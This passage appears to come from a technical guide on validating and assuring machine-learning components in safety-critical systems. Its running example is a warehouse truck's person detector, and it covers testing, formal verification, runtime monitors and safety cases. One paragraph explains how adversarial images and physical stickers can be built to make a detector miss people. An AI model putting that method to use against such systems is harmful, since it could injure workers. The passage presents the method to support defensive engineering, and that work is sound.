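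Changing the model also resets the count to zero. If the detector misses someone after two million encounters and the developers retrain it, the new model may well be better, but those encounters are evidence only about the old one. Developers who fix each failure and keep adding to the same total will eventually report a large number that combines encounters from several different models and can't be used as evidence for any one of them.

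The encounters also have to be separate events. If one volunteer walks in front of the truck 299 times, or the developers count each of the ten images in an encounter as a trial, the total greatly overstates the evidence.

### Testing by scenario

Random encounters are an inefficient way to find a known weakness. The detector in the earlier example missed about 60% of people in dark overalls at the dim end of an aisle, but only one encounter in 1,000 was with such a person. In an ordinary trial, the truck would run for an average of about 1,700 hours before its first such miss. If a volunteer in dark overalls deliberately crouched in that spot, the detector would have a 99% chance of missing them at least once in five attempts.

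In scenario-based testing, developers take such situations from the hazard analysis and recreate each one many times with small variations. They can also set a separate target for each scenario. The detector's limit for crouching people was one miss in 20,000, so 60,000 varied encounters with no misses would support it. That trial would be expensive but possible. The remaining encounters make up 99% of the total and share the other half of the permitted failures, so their limit is about one miss in two million. Demonstrating that would take about six million encounters. Scenario tests are therefore much better at finding weaknesses than at proving that none remain.

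TR 5469 suggests that developers include rare but serious events in the test data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. They must then correct for the added events when they calculate the overall miss rate. For instance, a simulator might place a person in dark overalls at the dim end of the aisle in one encounter out of ten instead of one in 1,000. In 100,000 simulated encounters, this situation would occur 10,000 times instead of 100. If an improved detector missed 6 of the 10,000, this situation would contribute 0.0006 × 0.001, or 0.6 misses per million real encounters. If the situation actually occurred five times as often as the developers thought, it would contribute 3 per million and exceed the limit by itself.

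### Checking the simulator

Developers usually need more than one kind of simulation. They can begin with the model alone in a simulated warehouse, then test the complete software, and finally feed simulated images to the computer that will go into the truck. Engineers call these stages model, software and hardware in the loop. (They abbreviate the second to SIL, so "SIL-tested" in a brochure may have nothing to do with a safety integrity level.)

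TR 5469 lists four qualities to assess before developers use simulation to validate or approve an AI system. The examples in the last column apply them to the truck.

| Quality | What the developers must show | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | The simulator represents the conditions that matter to the test | It models dim light if the truck works at night |
| Capability | The tests can reveal the faults in question | The simulated camera can blur, so a test can show what blur does |
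| Correctness | The simulator's own code and calculations are sound | Light falls off properly with distance from a lamp |
| Accuracy | The results match measurements from the real world | The simulated truck stops where the real one does |

The developers can check the simulator's accuracy in stages. They first compare the separate models of the warehouse, the camera, and the truck's motors and brakes with measurements. They then test the truck's motion together with its surroundings, the camera together with its surroundings, and finally everything together. Testing the parts first helps because errors can cancel out when the parts are combined. A simulator that makes people slightly too easy to detect and brakes slightly too weak might still predict the right stopping point, but it would mislead the developers as soon as they changed either part.

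The developers should set the acceptable error before they compare simulated and real results. If a simulated stop from 2 metres per second takes 2.0 metres and the real one takes 2.1, the difference hardly matters to a truck with 2 metres to spare, but it could determine whether the truck hits someone who is only just far enough away. There is no standard simulator that a supplier can buy and cite. According to TR 5469, developers explain their simulation tools and assessors review them during certification. A manager can ask to see cases where the simulated and real results differed, because a supplier who cannot produce any has probably not searched for them thoroughly.

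### What physical tests add

Physical tests cover far fewer situations than simulations, but they include things that nobody thought to simulate. They are also good at revealing delays in the hardware. Suppose the truck's computer slows down when it gets hot, so that the camera, detector and controller take 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5. At 2 metres per second, the truck travels another 0.6 metres before it brakes, which a simulation that assumed 0.5 seconds would not reveal.

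Developers run two kinds of physical test. In structured tests, they repeat a known scenario under controlled conditions, such as a dummy sliding out from behind a rack. The results are easier to compare between versions of the truck than those of open trials, in which developers let the truck work normally and look for surprises. Open trials can reveal hazards missing from the analysis.

TR 5469 distinguishes on-site tests of the stopping function from tests of the detector. To test the stopping function, the developers repeat the stop enough times to show that quantities such as the stopping distance stay within their limits. To test the detector, they need a large database of test images, whose size depends on the target failure rate and the confidence they want. Thirty perfect stops in front of the customer may be good evidence that the brakes work, but they support only a claim that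 the detector's miss rate is below about one in ten.

### Robustness tests

A robustness test changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer and checks whether the model's answer is still correct. The truck's developers might take 1,000 images in which the detector finds a person, then darken each one in ten steps and record the step at which the detector misses the person. They can do the same with blur, glare, dirt on the lens and electrical noise. The results may show, for example, that the detector tolerates noise but fails quickly as the light dims, so the developers know where to test next.

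Some of these tests work without labels. If the developers flip an image from left to right, the detector should still find the same number of people. When the two counts differ, the developers know that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the correct number. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. It lets the developers use millions of unlabelled images from the warehouse, but it cannot catch a person whom the detector misses in both versions.

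Random changes to an input rarely produce the worst result. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model fail. To make one, an attacker starts with an image of a person and calculates how the detector's score would respond to a small change in each pixel. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then repeat the process many times. Each change may be too small to notice, but together they can push the score from 0.9 to below the detection threshold of 0.5. TR 5469 notes that models vulnerable to these attacks are generally robust to ordinary noise, so a model that does well in a noise test may still be vulnerable.

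An attacker may not need the truck's own model, because adversarial examples often work on models other than the one used to create them. They also don't need access to the image file, because stickers on physical objects had a similar effect in research cited by TR 5469. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add such examples to the training data with the correct answers. Other defences, such as MagNet and Defense-GAN, try to remove the alterations before the image reaches the model, but TR 5469 notes that both failed in some scenarios. If a supplier claims that its detector resists attack, the attackers in its tests should have known about the defence and tried to get around it.

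How much this matters depends on the product. TR 5469 says developers can sometimes leave out protection if the only people who could carry out an attack are also the only ones it could harm. A warehouse worker has little reason to wear a pattern that makes the truck run into them. But visitors and delivery drivers also come near the truck, and someone who wanted to cause an accident could stick the pattern on another person's jacket. A more likely problem is a printed shirt that happens to confuse the detector.

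### Formal verification

A search for adversarial examples can miss ones that exist. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. For example, the property might be that the detector still reports a person, and the set might be one test image and all the images that differ from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. A tool called a verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

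Many verifiers work by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its first layer calculates 2*x* − *y*, which must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Its second layer subtracts 2*x* from that result. A verifier that tracks only these ranges calculates that the output lies between −0.7 and 0.3, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.2. The true output is −*y*, which never rises above −0.1, but the verifier misses this because it treats the first layer's result and 2*x* as independent, when both depend on *x*.

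Splitting the range of *x* can make the proof succeed. The same calculation gives an output of at most 0.1 for *x* between 0.4 and 0.5, and the same limit for *x* between 0.5 and 0.6, so the property holds across the whole range. Real networks have thousands of inputs and connections, and each split doubles the number of cases. Much of the research in this field is about getting tighter ranges from fewer splits.

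In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to a real safety problem, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, the units that do the arithmetic, and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Because each input is a physical quantity, engineers could write sensible rules, such as what the network may advise when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues checked ten such rules. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

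The annual competition now gives verifiers 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem and also includes larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 16 sets of problems in the main track, and the 2026 competition had 24. The table shows what a verifier must prove in some of them.

| Problem set | Network | Property | Inputs covered |
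|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 networks with about 13,000 parameters each | The advice obeys a stated rule | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Object detector | A cut-down version of YOLOv2 | At least one box still reports the object | Small changes to an image of 52 by 52 pixels |
| Camera movement | Up to 7.4 million parameters | An indoor object keeps the same label | Tiny shifts or turns of the camera |
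| Image classifier | VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters | The image keeps the same label | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |
| Generated road images | Up to 68 million parameters | The vehicle appears at the requested distance | Ranges of five numbers that control the generator |

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. This is impressive progress, but the success rate may not hold for the networks a company might want to use. The competing teams vote on which problems count in the main track, and the researchers who submit problems often simplify the networks first. The object detector in the table, for example, has a much smaller core than the original YOLOv2, and its input images contain 8,112 pixel values, compared with about 6.2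 million in a high-definition colour image.

The input sets are often very small too. In one example from the report's camera problems, the camera moves by at most a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the warehouse truck covers in five millionths of a second.

### The price of a provable model

Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but such networks tend to be less accurate. One of the 2026 problem sets uses networks trained this way to sort small photographs into categories. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the second column shows how much each pixel's brightness may change. The last column counts only the photographs that the network labels correctly and whose label a verifier proved cannot change within that limit.

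| Photographs | Permitted change per pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

These results are for the narrower of two networks in each case, and the wider ones did little better. Requiring robustness to 8 steps instead of 2 reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 26 percentage points. A truck whose network provably resisted small changes to an image but missed four people in ten would be much more dangerous than the truck it replaced. Even with these networks, about 5% of the 60,000 checks ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

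Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the 2026 competition. The winner had one such case, another established tool had 94, and a newcomer had 955, which its developer blamed partly on a late bug. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers, and its organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

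Many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds each result, so a proved property can fail in the running network if it holds by only a very small margin. The truck's developers should therefore verify the converted model that will run on the truck, with its actual rounding, instead of the version they trained. They should also check what "verified" means in a supplier's report. Some tools in the competition can offer only a statistical guarantee for large networks, and one reports that a property holds when its search finds no violations, without proving that none exist.

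### A proof about pixels is not a proof about people

Suppose the developers prove that no change of up to two steps per pixel can alter the detector's output on any of 10,000 test images. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but all of them look almost identical to one of the 10,000. It does not cover a photograph of a different worker, or of the same worker half a metre to the left, because such a photograph differs from the test images by far more than two steps in many pixels.

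A detector can be proved robust on an image it gets wrong. In the earlier example, the third truck's detector gave a crouching person a score of 0.31, below its threshold of 0.5. A verifier might prove that no small change to the image can raise the score above 0.5. The detector would then be robust on this image, but it would miss the person in the original and in every slightly changed version.

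The developers would prefer to prove that the detector reports a person in every image that contains one, but they can't, because a trained detector lacks the complete specification that such a proof requires. ACAS Xu does not have this problem because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds rather than images.

Some researchers get around the problem by adding a second network that generates images. For the set of road images, five numbers control the vehicle's distance and the appearance of the surroundings. The verifier can then cover every combination of those numbers within a small range. The proof is then much closer to a statement about vehicles, but it covers only images that the generator can produce. For example, it leaves out vehicles with their doors open if the generator never learned to produce them.

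A safe stop also requires more than a correct answer from the network. Sasaki (2026) reports on a related competition in which verifiers check a network together with the machine it controls, over time. For the truck, this would mean proving that it stops before reaching the person, given the detector's outputs and the physics of braking. The methods work better for networks that receive a few measurements, such as speed and distance, than for those that process camera images. The truck's developers could reasonably use formal verification for a small learned braking model and treat a proof about the camera detector as an additional, very thorough robustness test.

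### Explanations as evidence

Explanation methods are meant to show which parts of an input influenced the model's answer. One method covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records how the model's score changes. If the detector's score for a worker drops from 0.9 to 0.3 whenever the patches hide the high-visibility vest, the vest probably matters a great deal. The results are usually shown as a heat map, with the influential areas in bright colours. This method works even if the supplier will not disclose the model's internal workings.

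The heat map gives the developers a good reason to test the detector on people without vests. They might photograph 200 workers twice, with and without the vest, and compare how many the detector misses. If it finds 199 with vests and 150 without, the photographs prove a serious weakness that the heat map only suggested.

A sensible heat map, however, is not evidence of safety. TR 5469 warns that an explanation can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. For instance, an explanation of a network's middle layers does not justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate that claim. An engineer who examines 500 heat maps and finds that the detector responded to the person in each one has learned only about those 500 images, all of which the detector may have handled correctly anyway.

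According to the report, demanding a full explanation of every class II system is currently impractical. The report describes explanations as more promising for comparing candidate models and for investigating accidents, if the truck recorded its images. In some cases, engineers may learn enough from a model to rewrite its rule as conventional software and test it in the ordinary way.

### Deciding when to stop

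The developers should decide how much testing is enough before they begin. Their plan should state how many encounters they need in each condition, which model they are testing, what counts as a miss and what they will do if one occurs. Otherwise, they may change the definition of a miss under pressure. Suppose that after 29,000 of 30,000 planned encounters, the truck fails to respond to someone, and the team decides that the person was too well hidden to count. They may be right, but somebody outside the team should make that decision.

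A realistic trial might run ten trucks for 8,000 hours each over a year. With one encounter an hour and no misses, the 80,000 encounters would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about one in 27,000. That figure is 37 times the truck's limit. Good results from scenarios, simulations and robustness tests would give the developers more reason to believe that the true rate is lower, but not a reliable estimate of it.

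An independent safeguard could close the gap. If it handled most of the people the detector missed, testing might need to show only that the detector misses no more than one person in 10,000. That would take 30,000 encounters without a miss, which ten trucks could collect in less than five months.

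## How can the rest of the system contain a wrong response?

Testing alone will not show that the truck's detector misses few enough people, so the developers can design the truck to depend less on the detector. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, designing an architecture that stays safe despite a failure is preferable to only improving the quality of the AI. The developers can then use ordinary methods to specify, review and test each part of the job they move out of the model.

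Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes three arrangements, which developers can combine. A supervision function keeps the model's commands within safe limits. A back-up function, built without AI, takes over when a monitor detects a problem. Redundant components do the same job separately, and the system combines their outputs.

### Limits that the model cannot exceed

Suppose the truck has a laser scanner that measures the clear distance ahead, and a short piece of conventional code that caps the speed. With half a second to react and braking at 1 metre per second squared, a truck travelling at *v* metres per second needs this distance to stop:

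stopping distance = 0.5 × *v* + *v*² ÷ 2

The code allows 2 metres per second when 3 metres are clear, and 1 metre per second when 1 metre is clear. The rest of the truck's software may request any speed, but the motors receive the lower of the requested speed and the cap. A reviewer can read this code line by line, and a tester can check it at every distance.

A speed cap can also help protect people no detector could find in time, such as someone who steps out from behind a rack 1 metre ahead. If the code treats the end of every rack as a place where a person may appear, the truck will already have slowed to 1 metre per second and will have just enough room to stop.

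TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using the model. For example, a cap of 1 metre per second throughout the warehouse would double journey times, and the warehouse would gain little from a detector that can find people 5 metres away.

The code must also allow for momentum. If the truck is travelling at 2 metres per second with only 2 metres clear ahead, a command to slow down comes too late. The supervision function has to track which combinations of speed and distance still allow a stop, and brake before the truck reaches one that doesn't. Control engineers use a method called barrier functions to prove that the truck stays within the safe combinations. The proof assumes a worst case for the brakes, so it no longer holds if a wet floor makes the real braking weaker than that.

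A supervision function can act only on what its sensors measure, and the truck's scanner can miss a worker who leans out from a raised platform. The developers need the camera to detect such people, so they also need to know how often both sensors miss the same person.

### When two sensors miss the same person

Suppose the camera detector misses 2% of encounters and the scanner misses 0.1%, and the truck stops if either one detects a person. In 100,000 encounters, the scanner misses 100 people. The truck fails to detect only those whom the camera also misses.

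| Camera's miss rate for people the scanner misses | People both miss in 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1, the truck's limit |
| 2%, if the failures are independent | 2 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

Multiplying the two miss rates gives a combined rate of 2 in 100,000, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If the camera fails in half of the cases that the scanner misses, the true rate is 25 times higher. The camera's overall miss rate could be 2% in either case, so managers cannot tell which applies from a supplier's data sheets for the two sensors.

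Some failures are likely to affect both sensors at once. Engineers call these common-cause failures. A pallet can hide a person from both sensors. Dark overalls are hard to see in a dim image and also reflect less laser light. The sensors may share a power supply or a bracket that a collision can bend, and both rely on the same controller and brakes.

The table also shows that independence would not be enough for this truck, because 2 in 100,000 is 20 times the limit of one in a million. To meet the limit, the camera may miss at most one in 1,000 of the people whom the scanner misses, even if nothing else on the truck ever fails. By the rule of three, the developers would need about 3,000 varied encounters with such people, without a miss, to show this. That is a large trial, but testing the whole function directly would take three million encounters.

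Changes to the warehouse could make the trial even smaller. If railings on the platforms reduced the scanner's misses from 100 to 10 in 100,000, the camera could be allowed to miss one in 100 of the people the scanner missed, and about 300 encounters would be enough. All of this depends on knowing which people the scanner misses and how often the truck meets them. The developers can work out much of that from the height and range of the laser beam.

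### Independent teams, shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to obtain independence by having separate teams write the same program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

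The programs were individually very reliable: six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 130 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some parts of the problem were harder than others. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of these programs failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities failed on the same cases.

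Knight and Leveson had studied one problem and short programs of up to about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They were careful to claim only that the reliability of multiple versions may be lower than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that the technique is useless. Some of its advocates attacked their experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the study had done.

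Developers usually cannot run enough tests to show that two programs fail independently. If each program fails once in 10,000 cases, independence predicts that both will fail on the same case once in 100 million, and confirming that rate would take about 300 million cases. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

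Machine learning adds ways for separate components to make the same mistake. Two detectors built by different companies may have been trained on the same public images, in which labellers missed the same half-hidden people. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors and types of AI. It also mentions running a calculation three times and taking a majority vote, which can correct a passing hardware error but not a performance insufficiency, because that would recur in all three runs.

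Different sensors are usually the most convincing of these measures, because engineers can give physical reasons why one should work when the other fails. A shared component, such as the single transformer in the design by Kirchner and colleagues, can still undo the benefit. A manager who sees two failure rates multiplied in a safety argument should ask for the test results on the cases where the first safeguard failed.

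### What runtime monitors catch

The second arrangement in TR 5469 needs a way to decide when the back-up should take over. A runtime monitor does this by checking the model's inputs, outputs or internal calculations while the truck is working. If the monitor detects a problem, it can stop the truck or hand control to a simpler program that drives slowly and relies on the scanner.

A monitor that relies on the model's own score can catch only some wrong responses. It could slow the truck whenever a score falls between 0.2 and 0.5, which would have helped the person who scored 0.31. However, TR 5469 warns that models often give wrong answers with high confidence. If the model gives a person a score near zero, the monitor cannot distinguish that image from one of an empty aisle.

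Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor called FAME that checks a model's output against a written rule. The rule required that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres keep a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. They ran a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator through 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of them (93.5%). The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, so the true false-alarm rate in such conditions could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). They give no false-alarm figure for the difficult runs, where false alarms would be more likely.

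With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79%. The rule also applies only after the detector has classified something as a pedestrian. In one run, the monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared in the glare, but a person whom the detector never found would not trigger the rule. The monitor missed two failures for a related reason, because the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it stores the true identity of every object, but a vehicle on the road would need another sensor to check it.

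FAME's main advantage is that its monitor is a small conventional program that engineers can review in the ordinary way. The monitor also used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. But even if it caught 93.5% of the truck's misses, which is optimistic, a miss rate of 2% per encounter would fall only to about 0.13%, still 1,300 times the limit.

Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, a task engineers call out-of-distribution detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating domain. The second compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual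 values inside the model. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 simulated test images. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's results.

| Monitor | Share of the model's errors rejected | Share of all images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 21% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar image | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Inside the model | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
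| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in the second and third columns. By that measure, the monitor of unfamiliar images was hardly better than chance, and the one inside the model was about twice as good. Together they caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected correct answers on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this makes the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. Some of these rejections are defensible, because a model should not operate outside its domain even if it happens to be right. The monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones may exist.

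*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained specifically to predict when a detector has missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision model and raises an alarm when they disagree. On 2,693 everyday photographs, with false alarms held to 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor. When several standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were used as the monitor instead, the figure was only about 65%.

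That improvement suggests that developers should train monitors on the failure they care about, but more than 15% of the people in accepted photographs still go undetected. False alarms would also be a problem on the truck. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means an average of one false alarm every two seconds. The truck would therefore have to combine evidence from several images before reacting, which uses time it may need for braking.

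### The monitor needs assurance too

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs is often a trained model itself, with the same problems as the model it checks. Its developers must choose its data, set its threshold and measure how many dangerous images it accepts. TR 5469 allows monitors that use AI, but developers should then justify the approach by considering how independent the monitor is of the main model.

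A monitor that recognises unusual images can still miss the detector's mistakes. A detector may cope well with a new type of lamp but fail on a posture that appears in its training images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contain examples the model gets wrong. If the truck's developers claim that the monitor protects people, they should therefore measure how many people it catches that the detector missed, rather than how many unusual images it recognises.

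In the runway study, the monitor's performance depended heavily on how the images were degraded. When Dario and colleagues added a small amount of electronic noise, the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected nearly all of them, including the 68% on which the model was still right. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. A supplier who reported only the noise test could truthfully claim that the monitor caught every error.

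Retraining the detector also affects the monitor. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the ideal monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs its model gets wrong, so a different model generally needs a different monitor. If retraining cures the truck's detector of one weakness and creates another, a monitor tuned to the old weakness may stop the truck unnecessarily and ignore the new failures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* accordingly notes that a change in the inputs may require developers to retrain both the model and the monitor and to revise the safety case. (Monitoring a whole fleet for gradual changes is a separate task that begins after release.)

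Some simple monitors avoid most of these difficulties. The truck's operating domain requires at least 100 lux at floor level, so a light meter and one line of code can slow the truck when an aisle is too dark. This check will not catch every mistake, but an engineer can calibrate the meter and test the code completely. Developers should usually build such checks before they consider a learned monitor.

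### Where stopping is not safe

The truck can normally stop when its monitor raises an alarm, but an aircraft about to land cannot, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard. Yang and Wang distinguish three responses. A fail-safe system moves to a condition of minimal risk, such as a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to another component that can continue the task. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed.

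Even the truck may need more than one of these. If it stops in front of a fire exit or on a ramp that other trucks use, it may endanger people who were not in its path. It could instead crawl to a marked bay at 0.5 metres per second, relying on the scanner for protection. At that speed it can stop in less than 40 centimetres.

TR 5469 requires the system to switch to its back-up while it can still reach a safe state. In an aircraft or a car, the back-up must then work until the vehicle reaches that state, and the monitor determines how often it has to do so. Suppose a car is allowed at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and its monitor activates the back-up once every 10 hours, nearly always because of a false alarm. The back-up may then fail in at most one activation in a million, even if nothing else in the car ever fails dangerously. If false alarms were ten times rarer, it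 could fail in one activation in 100,000. False alarms can therefore affect safety as well as convenience, so managers should ask what the product does after each one.

### The human supervisor

Many companies name a person as the last safeguard. The IET guide notes that people have a fairly good record of responding to dangerous situations, and they can deal with events that no designer foresaw. It also attributes many accidents to people who could not adapt quickly enough to unexpected conditions. Whether a person can be an effective safeguard for the truck depends mainly on how much time they have to respond.

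Suppose a supervisor watches the truck's video and can press a stop button. When someone is standing 5 metres ahead, the truck has one second left before it must brake. If the supervisor takes five seconds to notice the person, realise that the truck has not reacted and press the button, the truck will have travelled 10 metres. However conscientious the supervisor is, the developers therefore cannot claim any risk reduction from them in such an encounter.

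People are poor at watching for rare events, which makes the problem worse. A detector that missed one person in 10,000 would fail about once in 10,000 hours, since the truck meets one person an hour. A supervisor who watched one truck for 2,000 hours a year would wait five years, on average, for the first failure, and a better detector would make the wait longer. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver behind the wheel.

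Over-reliance can also remove the supervisor's independence. If the screen shows the image from the truck's camera, a worker in dark overalls may be as hard for the supervisor to spot as for the detector. If the software draws a box around each person it detects, the supervisor may start to look for boxes instead of people. Warehouse staff can also come to rely on the truck. If they expect it always to stop, and so step in front of it five times as often, the permitted miss rate falls to a fifth of what it was.

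The IET advises designers to define when control passes to a person and to make sure that, for every foreseen failure, a human response can bring the system to a safe state in time. Warnings should require little understanding of how the AI works. The simplest way to follow this advice is to have the truck stop before it requests help. The supervisor then has minutes to decide whether the truck may continue, and a slow answer only delays it.

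The supervisor's decision to let a truck continue still needs safeguards. If 20 trucks each stop for a shadow once a shift, the supervisor clears 20 false alarms a shift and may begin to press the button without looking. The truck could refuse to move until the scanner also reports a clear path, and the supervisor could check the view from a separate ceiling camera. Neither measure helps if the warehouse gives one person so many trucks that two alarms often arrive together.

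A claim that a person will intervene needs the same kind of evidence as a claim about a sensor. The developers should state which failure the person must notice, what information they will have and how long they have to act. They should then measure the response times of the people who will do the job, including at the end of a night shift, and design for the slow responses instead of the average. The IET lists distraction, noise, heat, fatigue and illness among the reasons users may perform worse than designers expect.

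The failures in these trials should come without warning, because a supervisor who expects one will respond faster. If the developers claim that the supervisor catches nine failures out of ten, the rule of three means they need about 30 unannounced trials with no late responses, spread across different supervisors and shifts. They can stage these safely with a dummy, or with recorded video while the truck is parked. If a company has never run such a trial, its safety calculation should assume that the supervisor catches no failures.

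## How is the evidence argued and independently checked?

The truck's developers now have trial results, dataset records, simulations and response-time tests, but none of these shows by itself that the truck is safe enough. An assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, connects such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test record, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assurance case also gives the context, meaning the conditions in which the claim holds, and the assumptions that the argument relies on without proving. Here is a short fragment for the truck.

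| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The truck fails to detect at most one person in a million |
| Context | This warehouse, version 3 of the detector, at most 2 metres per second, at least 100 lux |
| Argument | The truck stops if either sensor detects a person, so the developers multiply the two miss rates |
| First sub-claim | The laser scanner misses at most one person in 1,000 |
| Evidence | 3,000 encounters without a miss |
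| Second sub-claim | The camera detector misses at most one person in 1,000 |
| Evidence | 3,000 encounters without a miss |
| Assumption | The camera is no more likely to miss the people whom the scanner misses |
| Evidence | None |

The assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because the two sensors may miss the same people. If the camera misses half of the people the scanner misses, the truck exceeds the limit by a factor of 500, even if both trials were sound. A reader might never notice this assumption in a 200-page test report, but here it has its own line with no evidence beside it.

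Real cases contain hundreds of such lines, so engineers usually draw them as diagrams, often in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) caution that the notation helps people lay out an argument but does little to help them judge whether the evidence is good enough. Some developers also draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

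### AMLAS: six stages and their outputs

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), explains how developers can build an assurance case for a machine-learning component while they build the component. The last column applies each stage to the truck.

| Stage | What the developers do | Main outputs for the truck |
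|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet, given the rest of the system | The detector's limit on missed encounters |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for the model and check them | Limits for each posture and light level, with a record of the review |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements and separate images for development, internal tests and final verification |
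| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | The model, a log of development decisions and the internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that played no part in its development | Verification results and a log of the tests |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the system and test them together | Integration test results and a log of the model's errors |

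At each stage, developers also write part of the argument by filling in a template. If verification shows that the detector misses crouching people, the developers may have to return to the data stage, or even change the requirements, and then revise every part of the argument that depends on what they changed.

AMLAS covers only the component. Its top claim is that the component meets its assigned safety requirements. It assumes those requirements are correct and leaves the wider system's safety case to justify that assumption. If the truck's developers had undercounted the people in its path, they could have completed all six stages without error and still ended up with a limit that was too lenient. Chen and colleagues add that producing the evidence takes a lot of work, most of it manual.

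### What changes for reinforcement learning

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, as the truck's detector did. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours actions that earn more. A developer might train the truck's steering software this way.

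A reinforcement learning program has no fixed training set, because its own actions determine which situations it encounters. In AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues' adaptation of AMLAS, the data stage therefore produces three plans instead of three datasets, one each for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the system.

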